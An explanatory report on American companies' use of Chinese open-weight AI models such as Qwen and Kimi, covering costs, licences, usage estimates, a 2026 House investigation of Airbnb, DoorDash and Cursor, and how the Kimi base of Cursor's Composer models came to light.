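# American companies that run Qwen, Kimi and other Chinese AI models, and the dispute over it

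## How does an American company run a Chinese AI model, and how common is it?

Since 2025 a growing number of American companies have built products on Chinese AI models, chiefly Qwen, from the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, and Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot AI. Airbnb relies on Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor uses Kimi. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party complained about Airbnb's use of Qwen in a letter to the company. Companies like the models' low prices and the freedom to adapt them. Lawmakers and security agencies object that the models tie American businesses to suppliers answerable to the Chinese government. In April 2026 the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (together, the House committees) began a joint investigation, and they published their findings in November.

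### Weights, base models and post-training

A language model is, in practice, a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model answers. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download, adapt and run the weights, subject to a licence. The files can be very large. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that Moonshot's July 2026 model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers) and takes up 1.56 terabytes.

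Most companies that want their own AI model start from an existing one, called the base model, and train it further for a particular job. This post-training can mean fine-tuning on examples of good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Harvey, a San Francisco firm that sells AI to lawyers, post-trained Kimi K3 and named the result Harvey Tenet. In *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen (2026) repeats the firm's description of the model as "state-of-the-art" on complex legal tasks.

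Besides Qwen and Kimi, the main Chinese model families are DeepSeek, from the company of the same name, and GLM, from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. DeepSeek's cheap model of early 2025 shook the American technology industry. By July 2026, experts rated the newest GLM and Kimi models as nearly equal to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026).

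### Three ways to run one

The simplest way is to pay for the developer's API, which lets a company's software send requests to servers that the developer runs. With Kimi, the developer is Moonshot AI, which receives the prompt and any customer data in it, collects the fee, and can end the service. On August 31, 2026, Moonshot retired Kimi K2.5 on its platform, and requests for that model have since returned a "model not found" error. According to Moonshot's *Model Pricing* page, the whole K2 series will be retired by the end of December and closed to new customers from October 31. Retiring models is ordinary, and American developers do it too, but Moonshot decides when a model is no longer available through its API.

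A company can instead buy access to the same model from an inference provider, a firm such as Fireworks AI or Groq that runs models on its own servers. The provider receives both the prompts and the payment. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* argues that a Chinese model may earn money mostly for companies other than its developer: the American cloud company that serves it, the maker of the chips, and the gateway that routes the requests. Moonshot cannot switch off a copy that a provider has downloaded, but its conditions may still apply to the provider's customers. Databricks, an American data company that sells access to Kimi, forbids its customers from using the model or its output to build anything that competes with Kimi.

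The provider can also drop a model. Doubleword withdrew Kimi K2.6 on October 30, 2026 and recommended GLM 5.3 instead, according to its *Kimi K2.6* page. If a model's weights are open, the customer can at least look for another provider. When Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison counted seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models and passes each request to a host. A buyer who cares where the data goes has to check which host receives it.

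Self-hosting means that a company runs the downloaded weights on servers it owns or rents. No outside model company sees the data, and the developer receives nothing unless the licence requires a fee. The company pays for hardware, electricity and engineers. The largest models are demanding to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page in Dell's catalogue, for example, lists only one compatible platform, a server with Nvidia's B300 chips. The developer has no technical way to cut off a self-hosted copy and can only decline to publish the next version.

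### What it costs

Sellers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages three or four characters in English, and they charge more for output (the text a model generates) than for input (the text it is given). Moonshot launched Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 at $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. At those prices, a company that uses 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens pays 100 × $0.95 + 20 × $4, or $175. In June, OpenAI's *API Pricing* page listed GPT-5.5, then its flagship, at $5 and $30, so the same number of tokens cost $1,100.

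| Period (2026) | Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | Kimi K2.6 | $0.95 | $4 | $175 |
| April to June | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | $1,100 |
| July | Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 | $600 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $1,100 |
| Late November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 | $400 |
| Late November | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $400 |
| Late November | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $800 |
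| Late November | DeepSeek V4 Pro (off-peak) | $0.66 | $1.98 | $106 |

The American bill was more than six times the Kimi bill in spring, but less than twice as large in July. In August, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol to $4 and $20, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. That lowered the American bill to $800, against $600 for K3. By November 25, when the billing-software company Solvimon checked the price lists for *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), Moonshot's new flagship cost the same as GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two newest models.

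How much of the saving has gone depends on the comparison. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and Opus costs twice as much. But list prices don't reflect how many tokens a model uses on a job. K3 generates long reasoning on every request, and Solvimon cites an Artificial Analysis finding that comparable tasks cost 50 to 70 percent more on K3 than on a GPT-5.6 model with similar rates. A company that cares only about price would now look at DeepSeek, or at Mistral Large 4, a French open-weight model that would process the same number of tokens for $112.

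### What the licences ask

Through 2025 the licences imposed few conditions. The Decoder, reporting on a Stanford analysis, found that the leading Chinese models used Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard software licences that permit almost any use, including resale. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, Moonshot added one condition to the MIT text. Any product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the model's name on its interface. Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending*, reports the same thresholds for Kimi K2.5. The condition costs no money, but as worded for K2 it covers derivative works, so a company cannot avoid it by post-training the model and renaming it.

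Kimi K3's licence goes further by requiring some businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The requirement applies if a business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, a threshold every large cloud company already exceeds through its other revenue. The blog Interconnected expects Moonshot to get a share of the revenue from these agreements, and interprets the licence as leaving a company's internal use free.

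Alibaba released earlier Qwen models under the permissive licences, but it released Qwen 3.6-Plus without weights, so a company that wants that model has to use an API. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, published the weights of its M2.7 but requires written permission for commercial use. The House committees' report describes these moves as the start of a "monetization phase" and adds that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. American companies would keep the copies they already have, but those that have built around a model family and count on free successors may not get them.

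### How common the use is

Published figures for the Chinese share run from a few percent to nearly nine-tenths, because they measure different things.

One of the high figures is a share of downloads: the House committees' report credits Chinese models with 41 percent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the leading repository. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, found in March that Qwen had the largest family of models there, with more than 100,000 derivatives. But download counts don't measure how many American companies run these models, because students and hobbyists also download them, automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, and users come from every country. They also don't measure how much each copy is used, which can range from not at all to serving millions of customers.

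Traffic on routers such as OpenRouter comes closer to measuring actual use. In mid-July 2026, Chinese models held the top five places there by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Minevich's Fortune commentary, *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (2026), put their share at more than 60 percent of the platform's weekly traffic of over 20 trillion tokens. A year earlier, their share had peaked at nearly 30 percent. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reported that figure as a share of global use, but it covered only OpenRouter. The platform attracts developers who shop around between models, many of them outside the United States (Chinese was the second most common language of its prompts), and its data do not include companies that contract directly with OpenAI or Anthropic.

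Chinese models took 89 percent of American enterprises' spending on open models, according to Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that had the pollster Morning Consult survey 400 decision-makers at American companies in September 2026. Kimi had 61 percent, DeepSeek 15, GLM 11 and Qwen 3, while Llama, from the American company Meta, had 7. These figures come from *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an account of Menlo's report by the Chinese news site 观察者网.

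The 89 percent is a share of a market that is small in dollar terms. Menlo estimated open-model use at 2.9 quadrillion tokens a month, at an average price of 13 cents per million. That comes to about $380 million a month, or $4.5 billion over a year at the same rate. Menlo put enterprise spending on AI in 2026 at $177 billion. Even if American enterprises used all those tokens, open models of all nationalities would account for under 3 percent of that spending. By Menlo's own measure, open models have 19 percent of the market, up from 11 percent in 2025. Router data covers only a small part of open-model use, as OpenRouter's 20 trillion tokens a week amount to about 3 percent of Menlo's total for open models.

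Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic, whose closed models compete with the Chinese ones. *Executive Summary*, an online review of AI market data, calls that caveat "mandatory" for anyone who cites the firm's numbers. The investment is most clearly relevant to another of Menlo's findings, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 69 percent of the spending. It is less clear which way the investment would bias the 89 percent figure.

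Other business surveys disagree about open models in general. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies and described "an emerging oligopoly" of suppliers. They published the survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, in January, before K3, for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm with a stake in OpenAI. AI.cc looked at its own customers' traffic and found that open models accounted for 38 percent of enterprise tokens in early 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Enterprise AI Costs Crash 67%*. AI.cc sells access to many models, so it gains when customers mix them.

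Payment records don't depend on what executives say in a survey. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* uses spending data from businesses that use Ramp's financial software. Among those that paid for any AI in June 2026, 5.8 percent paid a platform that serves open and Chinese models. Fortune (2026) gives 6.1 percent for July, up from 4.5 percent in January. Ramp calls this an imperfect proxy because the platforms also sell American open models. Of the businesses that used these platforms, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, and the median one spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times the median for all AI-spending businesses. These are heavy users adding a cheaper model for some tasks. Companies say little about this in public, but what they do say fits that pattern. Chan and O'Brien report, for example, that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase described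 switching to Chinese models to cut costs. Because Ramp counts businesses and OpenRouter counts tokens, a few heavy users can make up a small share of Ramp's count and a large share of OpenRouter's.

Nearly all of these measures miss self-hosting. A company that downloads Qwen once and runs it on its own machines for a year adds one download to Hugging Face's tally, and nothing to OpenRouter's traffic or to the payments for model access that Ramp can see. This may partly explain why Qwen leads in derivatives but takes 3 percent of the spending in Menlo's data, while Kimi K3, which is too large for most companies to host, leads among the models they pay for. The House committees' report, in its first finding, calls the use of Chinese models wide but "hard to track", because a company can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside another product without disclosing where it came from.

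## What have Airbnb, Chamath Palihapitiya and DoorDash said about their use?

A self-hosted model leaves almost no public trace, so much of what outsiders know about American use of Chinese models comes from the users. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya each praised a Chinese model. In July 2026, Andy Fang, a co-founder of the delivery company DoorDash, described his company's use of another. Airbnb and DoorDash later gave the House committees far more detail.

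### Airbnb and Qwen

On October 21, 2025, Airbnb updated the AI tools in its app, and Bloomberg interviewed Chesky, mostly about why Airbnb had not connected the app to ChatGPT. He thought OpenAI's tools for outside apps were not "quite ready". *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app* (Lung, 2025) also reports what he said in passing about the AI agent that answers customers' questions in the app. The agent ran on 13 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. "We're relying a lot on Alibaba's Qwen model," Chesky said, and he called it "very good" and "fast and cheap". Airbnb also had OpenAI's latest models, but "we typically don't use them that much in production", meaning in the live service, because other models were faster and cheaper.

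A company that builds an agent from several models can give each step of a conversation to the cheapest model that does it well enough. For example, a small model might sort the questions while a larger one writes the replies. Chesky did not say which steps Qwen handled, or how much of the work he meant by "a lot".

Airbnb had offered the agent to all its American users, in English, since May 2025. The October update added buttons and links that let a customer change or cancel a reservation without a human representative. Airbnb said 15 percent fewer users now needed a representative, and the average time to resolve a case had fallen from nearly three hours to six seconds. The six-second average presumably covers only cases the agent resolves alone, since no human could work that fast.

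By August 2026, Airbnb's agent was resolving nearly 45 percent of customer inquiries, according to PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026). The figure had been about a third two quarters earlier, and support costs per booking fell by roughly 16 percent, according to AI Founders' *Airbnb's AI Now Solves Nearly Half Its Support Issues* (2026). The percentage counts only conversations that start with the bot, as AI Founders points out, so it overstates the agent's share of all support work.

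These results can't be credited to Qwen alone, because they compare the agent with Airbnb's service at an earlier date, and Airbnb changed both the buttons and the software behind them between the two. To measure Qwen's contribution, Airbnb would have to replace it with another model and keep everything else the same.

### Palihapitiya and Kimi

Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive, founded the investment firm Social Capital and co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast about technology and business. In October 2025 he said his team had moved significant workloads to Kimi K2, running on Groq. He called it "way more performant and frankly just a ton cheaper" than OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley* (2025). The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) reports that the work had previously run on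 Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to models from several developers.

Palihapitiya had therefore changed both the model and the company that ran it. Groq designs its own chips for running models, and their main selling point is speed. By "performant", he could have meant either that Kimi was fast or that its answers were better. Much of the credit for speed may belong to Groq's hardware, but better answers would be due to Kimi.

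He also had money in Groq, which began in 2016. TubeGraph, a site that summarizes podcasts, describes him as its seed investor. Recode China AI concludes that he "was actually advocating for Groq", and that his comment showed only by accident how attractive Chinese models had become. His stake is a reason to discount his comparison of Groq with Amazon, but less of a reason to discount what he said about Kimi's price, because Groq could also earn money from hosting other open models. The price gap also existed outside Groq. On OpenRouter, Kimi K2 cost $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a fifth or less of what Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.

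Palihapitiya's company did not find it easy to change models. Spoken Goods' *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models* (2025) summarizes the *All-In* episode of October 3, which is probably the one with the Kimi remarks. The hosts discussed a new DeepSeek model that cost as little as a tenth of what American developers charged. Palihapitiya's company had to decide whether the lower price was worth the significant engineering effort and time needed to move a workload to it. Engineers tailor their instructions to a particular model, and those instructions can work badly on another, so they have to test everything again after a switch. When a cheaper model appears every few months, the saving may not last long enough to justify that work.

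That month Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, also released a tool that lets customers post-train open models. The Wire China counted eight Qwen models among those it offered. Thinking Machines sells the tool, and its customers choose whether to build on Qwen.

### The House investigation, April to July 2026

Chesky's aside brought Airbnb to the attention of Congress six months later. On April 29, 2026, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The two Republicans alleged that the companies' decisions to build on Chinese models "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day", according to the Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation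 into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026).

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee cited the Bloomberg interview in their letter to Chesky and wrote that Airbnb was relying on Qwen "over American alternatives". But Chesky had contrasted Qwen only with OpenAI's latest models, and had named both OpenAI and Google among the agent's suppliers.

The chairmen asked Airbnb to list, by May 13, every Chinese model it had deployed or was testing, and what each one did. They also asked for the results of any security tests, internal comparisons with other models, all communications with Chinese developers, and the monthly volume of customer data that Chinese models had processed. They wanted to know whether Airbnb ran each model on its own infrastructure or reached it through an API or an inference provider. This mattered because the letter's warning about customer data concerned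 remote APIs, and the chairmen evidently did not yet know whether Airbnb used one.

Airbnb and Anysphere did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky first responded publicly on May 20, the committees' deadline for an in-person briefing. He said lawmakers who worried that Chinese firms could get Americans' data were "misunderstanding" the technology, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb's Chesky Says US is 'Misunderstanding' Use of Chinese AI* (2026). He also said that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba or any other Chinese company, and that "we are not providing data to any Chinese companies".

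Both statements are compatible with heavy use of Qwen, which can run on American servers without Alibaba's involvement. Airbnb did use Alibaba's model, and "not a customer" describes only its commercial relations.

DoorDash, like Airbnb, drew the committees' attention through an executive's public remark. On July 6, Fang posted on X that DoorDash had put open-weight models into an internal system that reviews its programmers' code. The system sent harder tasks to an American frontier model and lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. In tests on DashBench, its own coding benchmark, DoorDash found that this arrangement scored better and cost less than the old one, which used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

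Kimi's share of that improvement is uncertain. The chairmen understood DoorDash to mean that the whole arrangement scored better, in which case the American model may have supplied part of the gain. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported instead that Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's newer Fable 5 had each beaten the older models. Both accounts describe a test that DoorDash designed and graded itself.

On July 31 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee sent DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, a letter that quoted Fang's post. The committees asked how DashBench worked and whether Kimi might have been trained on the test material. They requested an inventory of every Chinese model that DoorDash had evaluated or used since January 2025, with monthly costs. They also asked when DoorDash had learned of the allegations against Moonshot, which a White House official had accused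 on July 22 of copying American models. The documents were due on August 14 and a briefing on August 21. Like the April letters, this letter was a request, not a subpoena.

A DoorDash spokesperson told reporters that the company looked forward to discussing its safe use of AI, "including American-developed frontier models and open-weight models". The spokesperson did not specify there which country the open-weight models came from.

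The chairmen softened their tone between April and July. In the first letter, they told Chesky that companies adopting Chinese models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". In July they granted that such models could offer competitive performance, lower costs and more control, and that running them on infrastructure the company chose "may mitigate certain data governance and vendor dependency risks". They still wanted to know how Moonshot developed its models and how the models would behave with access to DoorDash's code. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) mentions "productive discussions" with Airbnb and Anysphere in the months between, which may explain the change.

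### What the companies told investigators

The committees published their report on November 20. The House Homeland Security Committee said they had collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from the three companies, and that all three had briefed them. The figures below are therefore the companies' own, as the committees relayed them. Smalley (2026) asked the companies for comment on the report for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, but none immediately responded.

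Airbnb said that it runs customized versions of Qwen on the infrastructure of service providers in the United States. One use is the AI assistant, which handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. The other is a fine-tuned model that summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Summarizing is the larger use by these counts, but Chesky did not mention it in the 2025 interview, and customers may never see the summaries, which are presumably for staff. Qwen may not generate every reply in the assistant's 80,000 interactions if the assistant still combines several models, as it did in 2025.

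DoorDash used many more Chinese models than Fang's post suggested. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way. It defined "non-trivial" as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs.

DoorDash may have counted separate generations or sizes of a model as different families. Outsiders usually treat Qwen or Kimi as one family, and by that count six developers would be unlikely to supply 25. The $5,000 threshold is low for a company of DoorDash's size, since 25 families at $5,000 each come to only $125,000. But $5,000 buys a lot of work from a cheap model. At Kimi K2.6's launch prices, it would pay for about 2.9 billion input tokens and 570 million output tokens. A family that passed the threshold was probably used for more than one engineer's experiment,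 but it may not have been important to the business.

DoorDash also estimated how long it would need to stop using the Chinese models. Replacing one that was part of a larger system could take up to six months, but the company could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The estimate suggests that the difficulty of switching, which Palihapitiya's company had faced a year earlier, depends mostly on how much other software a company has built around the model. In their foreword, the chairmen warn that replacing Chinese models "can take months of work". DoorDash's estimate supports that warning for one model but counts against it for most of the company's other uses.

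Both companies told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. This supports Chesky's claim in May that Airbnb was not Alibaba's customer. The committees also accepted much of his point about data. They judged that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when a model runs on American servers, according to IANS. They still object to how the models behave and how much American companies come to depend on them.

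The committees were interested in Anysphere mainly because it sold a product under its own name that contained a base model from Moonshot. They called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation in them that any of the three had broken a law.

### "A lot" of Qwen, or "overwhelmingly" American models?

Two days before the report came out, Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", which seems hard to reconcile with Chesky's 2025 remark. Reuters had asked for comment after learning that the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Airbnb said it used "only a limited number of China-origin models", all through approved American service providers, according to the Reuters story *Donald Trump administration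 weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, published in The Jerusalem Post.

Airbnb may have changed its mix of models in the thirteen months between the two statements. American developers cut their prices in 2026, which weakened one of Chesky's reasons for preferring Qwen. Airbnb could also have added American models for new purposes and kept Qwen for existing ones. The figures it gave the committees show that it had not dropped Qwen.

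The statements may also measure different things. Chesky was talking about one customer-service agent, while "AI activity" could cover everything Airbnb does with AI, including any tools its programmers use. Airbnb did not say whether it measures activity in tasks, tokens or spending. The two Qwen uses in the report add up to about 330,000 tasks a day, so if Airbnb counts tasks, American models would have to perform nearly 3 million a day to make up 90 percent of the total. They could reach that share with fewer tasks if Airbnb counts tokens, because a coding agent can process far more text on one job than a model that summarizes a phone call. They would need even fewer if it counts spending, since Qwen is cheap.

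Or Airbnb may have changed only what it emphasized. "A limited number" describes how many models it uses, and a single model can do a lot of work. In 2025 Chesky was explaining to a business reporter why a purchase made sense, while in 2026 the company was responding to a plan that Reuters likened to a "name and shame" campaign and had good reason to emphasize its American suppliers.

The simplest explanation is that the two statements use different measures, since they plainly have different subjects, but the other explanations remain possible. Even a full answer from Airbnb to the committees' April request for monthly data volumes would not settle the matter, because the request covered only the Chinese models. Calculating their share would require the same figures for the American models.

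## Which American coding agents are built on Chinese models, and must customers be told?

Airbnb and DoorDash executives named their Chinese models without being asked. The makers of coding agents, programs that write, edit and test software on a user's instructions, have been less forthcoming. Cursor has confirmed that Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, but it confirmed this for Composer 2 only after outsiders had found out. The base models of Cursor's original Composer and of SWE-1.5, from the start-up Cognition, have been inferred but not confirmed. Officials and lawmakers have proposed requiring companies to disclose such origins, but neither of their main proposals is binding yet.

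### Clues from autumn 2025

Cursor released Composer 1 on October 29, 2025. Willison (2025), in *Composer*, noticed that the announcement described the training at some length but didn't say whether Cursor had started from an existing open-weight model. Asked about this on the forum Hacker News, Cursor researcher Sasha Rush replied, "Our primary focus is on RL [reinforcement learning] post-training." Rush was blunter about a rumor that Cheetah, an earlier Cursor preview, was based on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, calling it "Straight up untrue". The contrast made people suspicious, but it isn't evidence that Cursor used any particular model.

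Users had found other clues. According to Recode China AI, a partner at the investment firm Alley Corp said that Composer's "inner monologue" had switched to Chinese while he was working and would not switch back. A developer replied that Composer used the same tokenizer as DeepSeek's models.

Cognition, which makes the Devin agent and owns the code editor Windsurf, released SWE-1.5 at about the same time. It said it had chosen "a strong open-source model as the base" but did not name it. A developer reportedly got the model to say it was built on Zhipu's GLM, and a partner at Menlo Ventures passed on speculation that the version was GLM-4.6. Zhipu's official X account then reposted the launch announcement with congratulations. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* treats the repost as confirmation by Windsurf, but it came from Zhipu, which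 had an interest in the credit. The repost is still some evidence, because Cognition could easily have embarrassed Zhipu with a denial.

Later releases have not settled which base models Composer 1 and SWE-1.5 used. In 2026 Cursor admitted that it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, but Composer 1 cannot have used that model, because Moonshot did not release it until January 2026. Cognition has since previewed SWE-1.6, which scored 51.7 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, up from 40.1 percent for SWE-1.5. Aigazine attributes the gain to more computing power and better reinforcement learning. Those could raise the score of any base model, so the gain doesn't help identify which one Cognition used.

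### How strong the clues are

A clue's strength depends on how much more often it appears in models built on the suspected base than in other models. Suppose that 90 percent of models with a Chinese base sometimes reason in Chinese, and 30 percent of other models do too. Seeing a model reason in Chinese would then triple the odds that it has a Chinese base, which is not enough to prove that it has one.

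The real percentages are unknown, but American models also produce stray Chinese. Users saw OpenAI's o1 reason in Chinese in early 2025. Developers train nearly all large models on text in many languages, and reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct result, whatever language the model reasons in.

A model's statements about its origin are also weak evidence. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House Select Committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek's V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT (Mahmood 2026). OpenAI has never released ChatGPT's weights, so V3 must have learned the name from its training text. Mahmood considers this a sign of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. SWE-1.5 could have learned to call itself GLM in the same way, or the developer's questions could have suggested the answer.

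A shared tokenizer is stronger evidence. The tokenizer is the list of text fragments into which a model divides its input, and the model has learned a separate set of weights for each fragment. Replacing the tokenizer means retraining those weights, so most companies that post-train a model keep its tokenizer. Outsiders can test for a match by sending the model odd strings and comparing the reported token counts with those from a public tokenizer. Agreement on many strings is unlikely to be chance. But anyone can copy a public tokenizer for a model trained from scratch, and different versions in a model family often share one. The claim about Composer 1 also rests on one developer's comment. If the claim is right, it suggests that Composer 1 was built on a DeepSeek model rather than Kimi, which has its own tokenizer.

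The best technical clue to a product's base model is a model identifier in its traffic. A coding tool sends this name to the server with its request. Engineers choose the name to route requests to the right model, and they don't normally expect customers to read it. The identifier can also show the model's version, which a tokenizer usually can't. But it may be out of date or a private nickname, and a company that wants to hide the base model can change it.

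### How the origin of Composer 2 came out

Cursor launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, without mentioning Kimi. It attributed the model's improvement partly to better "continued pretraining", which a specialist would understand to mean further training of an existing model, but it didn't name that model. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, told Bloomberg that Composer 2 had been trained only on code and "won't be able to write poems", according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). The claim about training only on code can only have been true of Cursor's own part of the training, since Kimi K2.5 is a general-purpose model.

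The Hill reports that an independent developer soon found an identifier in Cursor's traffic that named Kimi, while The Decoder credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model. Both accounts could be right if Moonshot's staff followed up on the developer's find.

On March 20 Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, saying it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership", which answered the suspicion that Cursor had taken the model without permission. Moonshot did not say in the post whether the agreement released Cursor from the Kimi licence's requirement that large products display the model's name.

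By March 21 Cursor had confirmed that its model was built on Kimi. Sanger conceded that leaving Kimi out of the launch post had been "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model. The Decoder suspects that Cursor kept quiet because naming Kimi would have shown that it couldn't build a frontier model itself. Cursor had reasons to look independent, since it was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI while selling access to their models, and it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion. But no public evidence proves that the omission was deliberate.

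Within days Cursor published a technical report that named Kimi K2.5 as the base model for Composer 2. Rush's post announcing the report, *A technical report on Composer 2*, thanked the team behind Kimi. Five months earlier Rush had sidestepped a question about Composer 1's base model.

### What "a quarter of the compute" means

When Cursor confirmed that its model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, its employee Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute (the amount of calculation used in training) spent on the final model had come from the base. That would mean Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. The Decoder reports the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which would leave out reinforcement learning. Robinson's figure more likely refers to total compute, because Cursor later gave a figure for Composer 2.5 that counts both pretraining and reinforcement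 learning.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Cursor's share of Composer 2's development. The team chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing possible base models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, their programming knowledge, their ability to track a program's state, and how efficiently they would run. It then continued the pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, using mostly code. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model attempted each coding task several times in a simulated Cursor session. Cursor rewarded good style as well as correct code, and penalized needless length.

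| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figures | none | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2, tested by Cursor | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4, tested by Cursor | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2's improvement over its base model depends heavily on the test. It beat the base by 25 points on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, but by less than one point on SWE-bench Multilingual, if Moonshot's figure is right. Cursor's training evidently made the model much better at the work Cursor trained it for.

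The share of compute measures training effort, not how much of Kimi's behavior is left. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating long attempts, each of which teaches the model fairly little. According to the technical report, the changes to the weights at each step were small enough to compress to "a handful of gigabytes", for a model with a trillion parameters, but many small steps can add up to a large change. The training started from Kimi's weights and was aimed at coding. Kimi's way of answering a question about Taiwan, say, could have survived because nothing in the training rewarded a different answer. It could also have changed as a side effect.

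The House committees overstate the case when they write that products made from a Chinese model each carry "the original model's training and behavior" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Some behavior probably carries over, but measuring how much requires putting the same questions to Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2. Outsiders can download Kimi for such a test, though they can access Composer only through Cursor's products.

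### Composer 2.5 and the move to Grok

Cursor kept Sanger's promise. Its product page, *Composer*, names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point for Composer 2.5, as it was for Composer 2. According to the page, additional training accounts for 85 percent of the compute, which leaves 15 percent for the base. If Cursor counted the base the same way both times, its own training grew from three times the compute used for Kimi to nearly six times. Cursor still doesn't disclose the data it used for that training, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

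The same page says that Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, using ten times the total compute. Because it is trained from scratch, this model has no Chinese base model. BestHub's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition* described such a model in June 2026. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on July 8 and said it had trained the model alongside Cursor. Grok 4.5 is probably the promised model, or an early version of it, though in early December Cursor's Composer page still described the larger model as in training.

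Even a model trained from scratch can learn from a Chinese one. Cursor says Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor's data on how developers work with agents. Some of those agents presumably ran Composer, in which case Grok 4.5 learned partly from the output of a model derived from Kimi.

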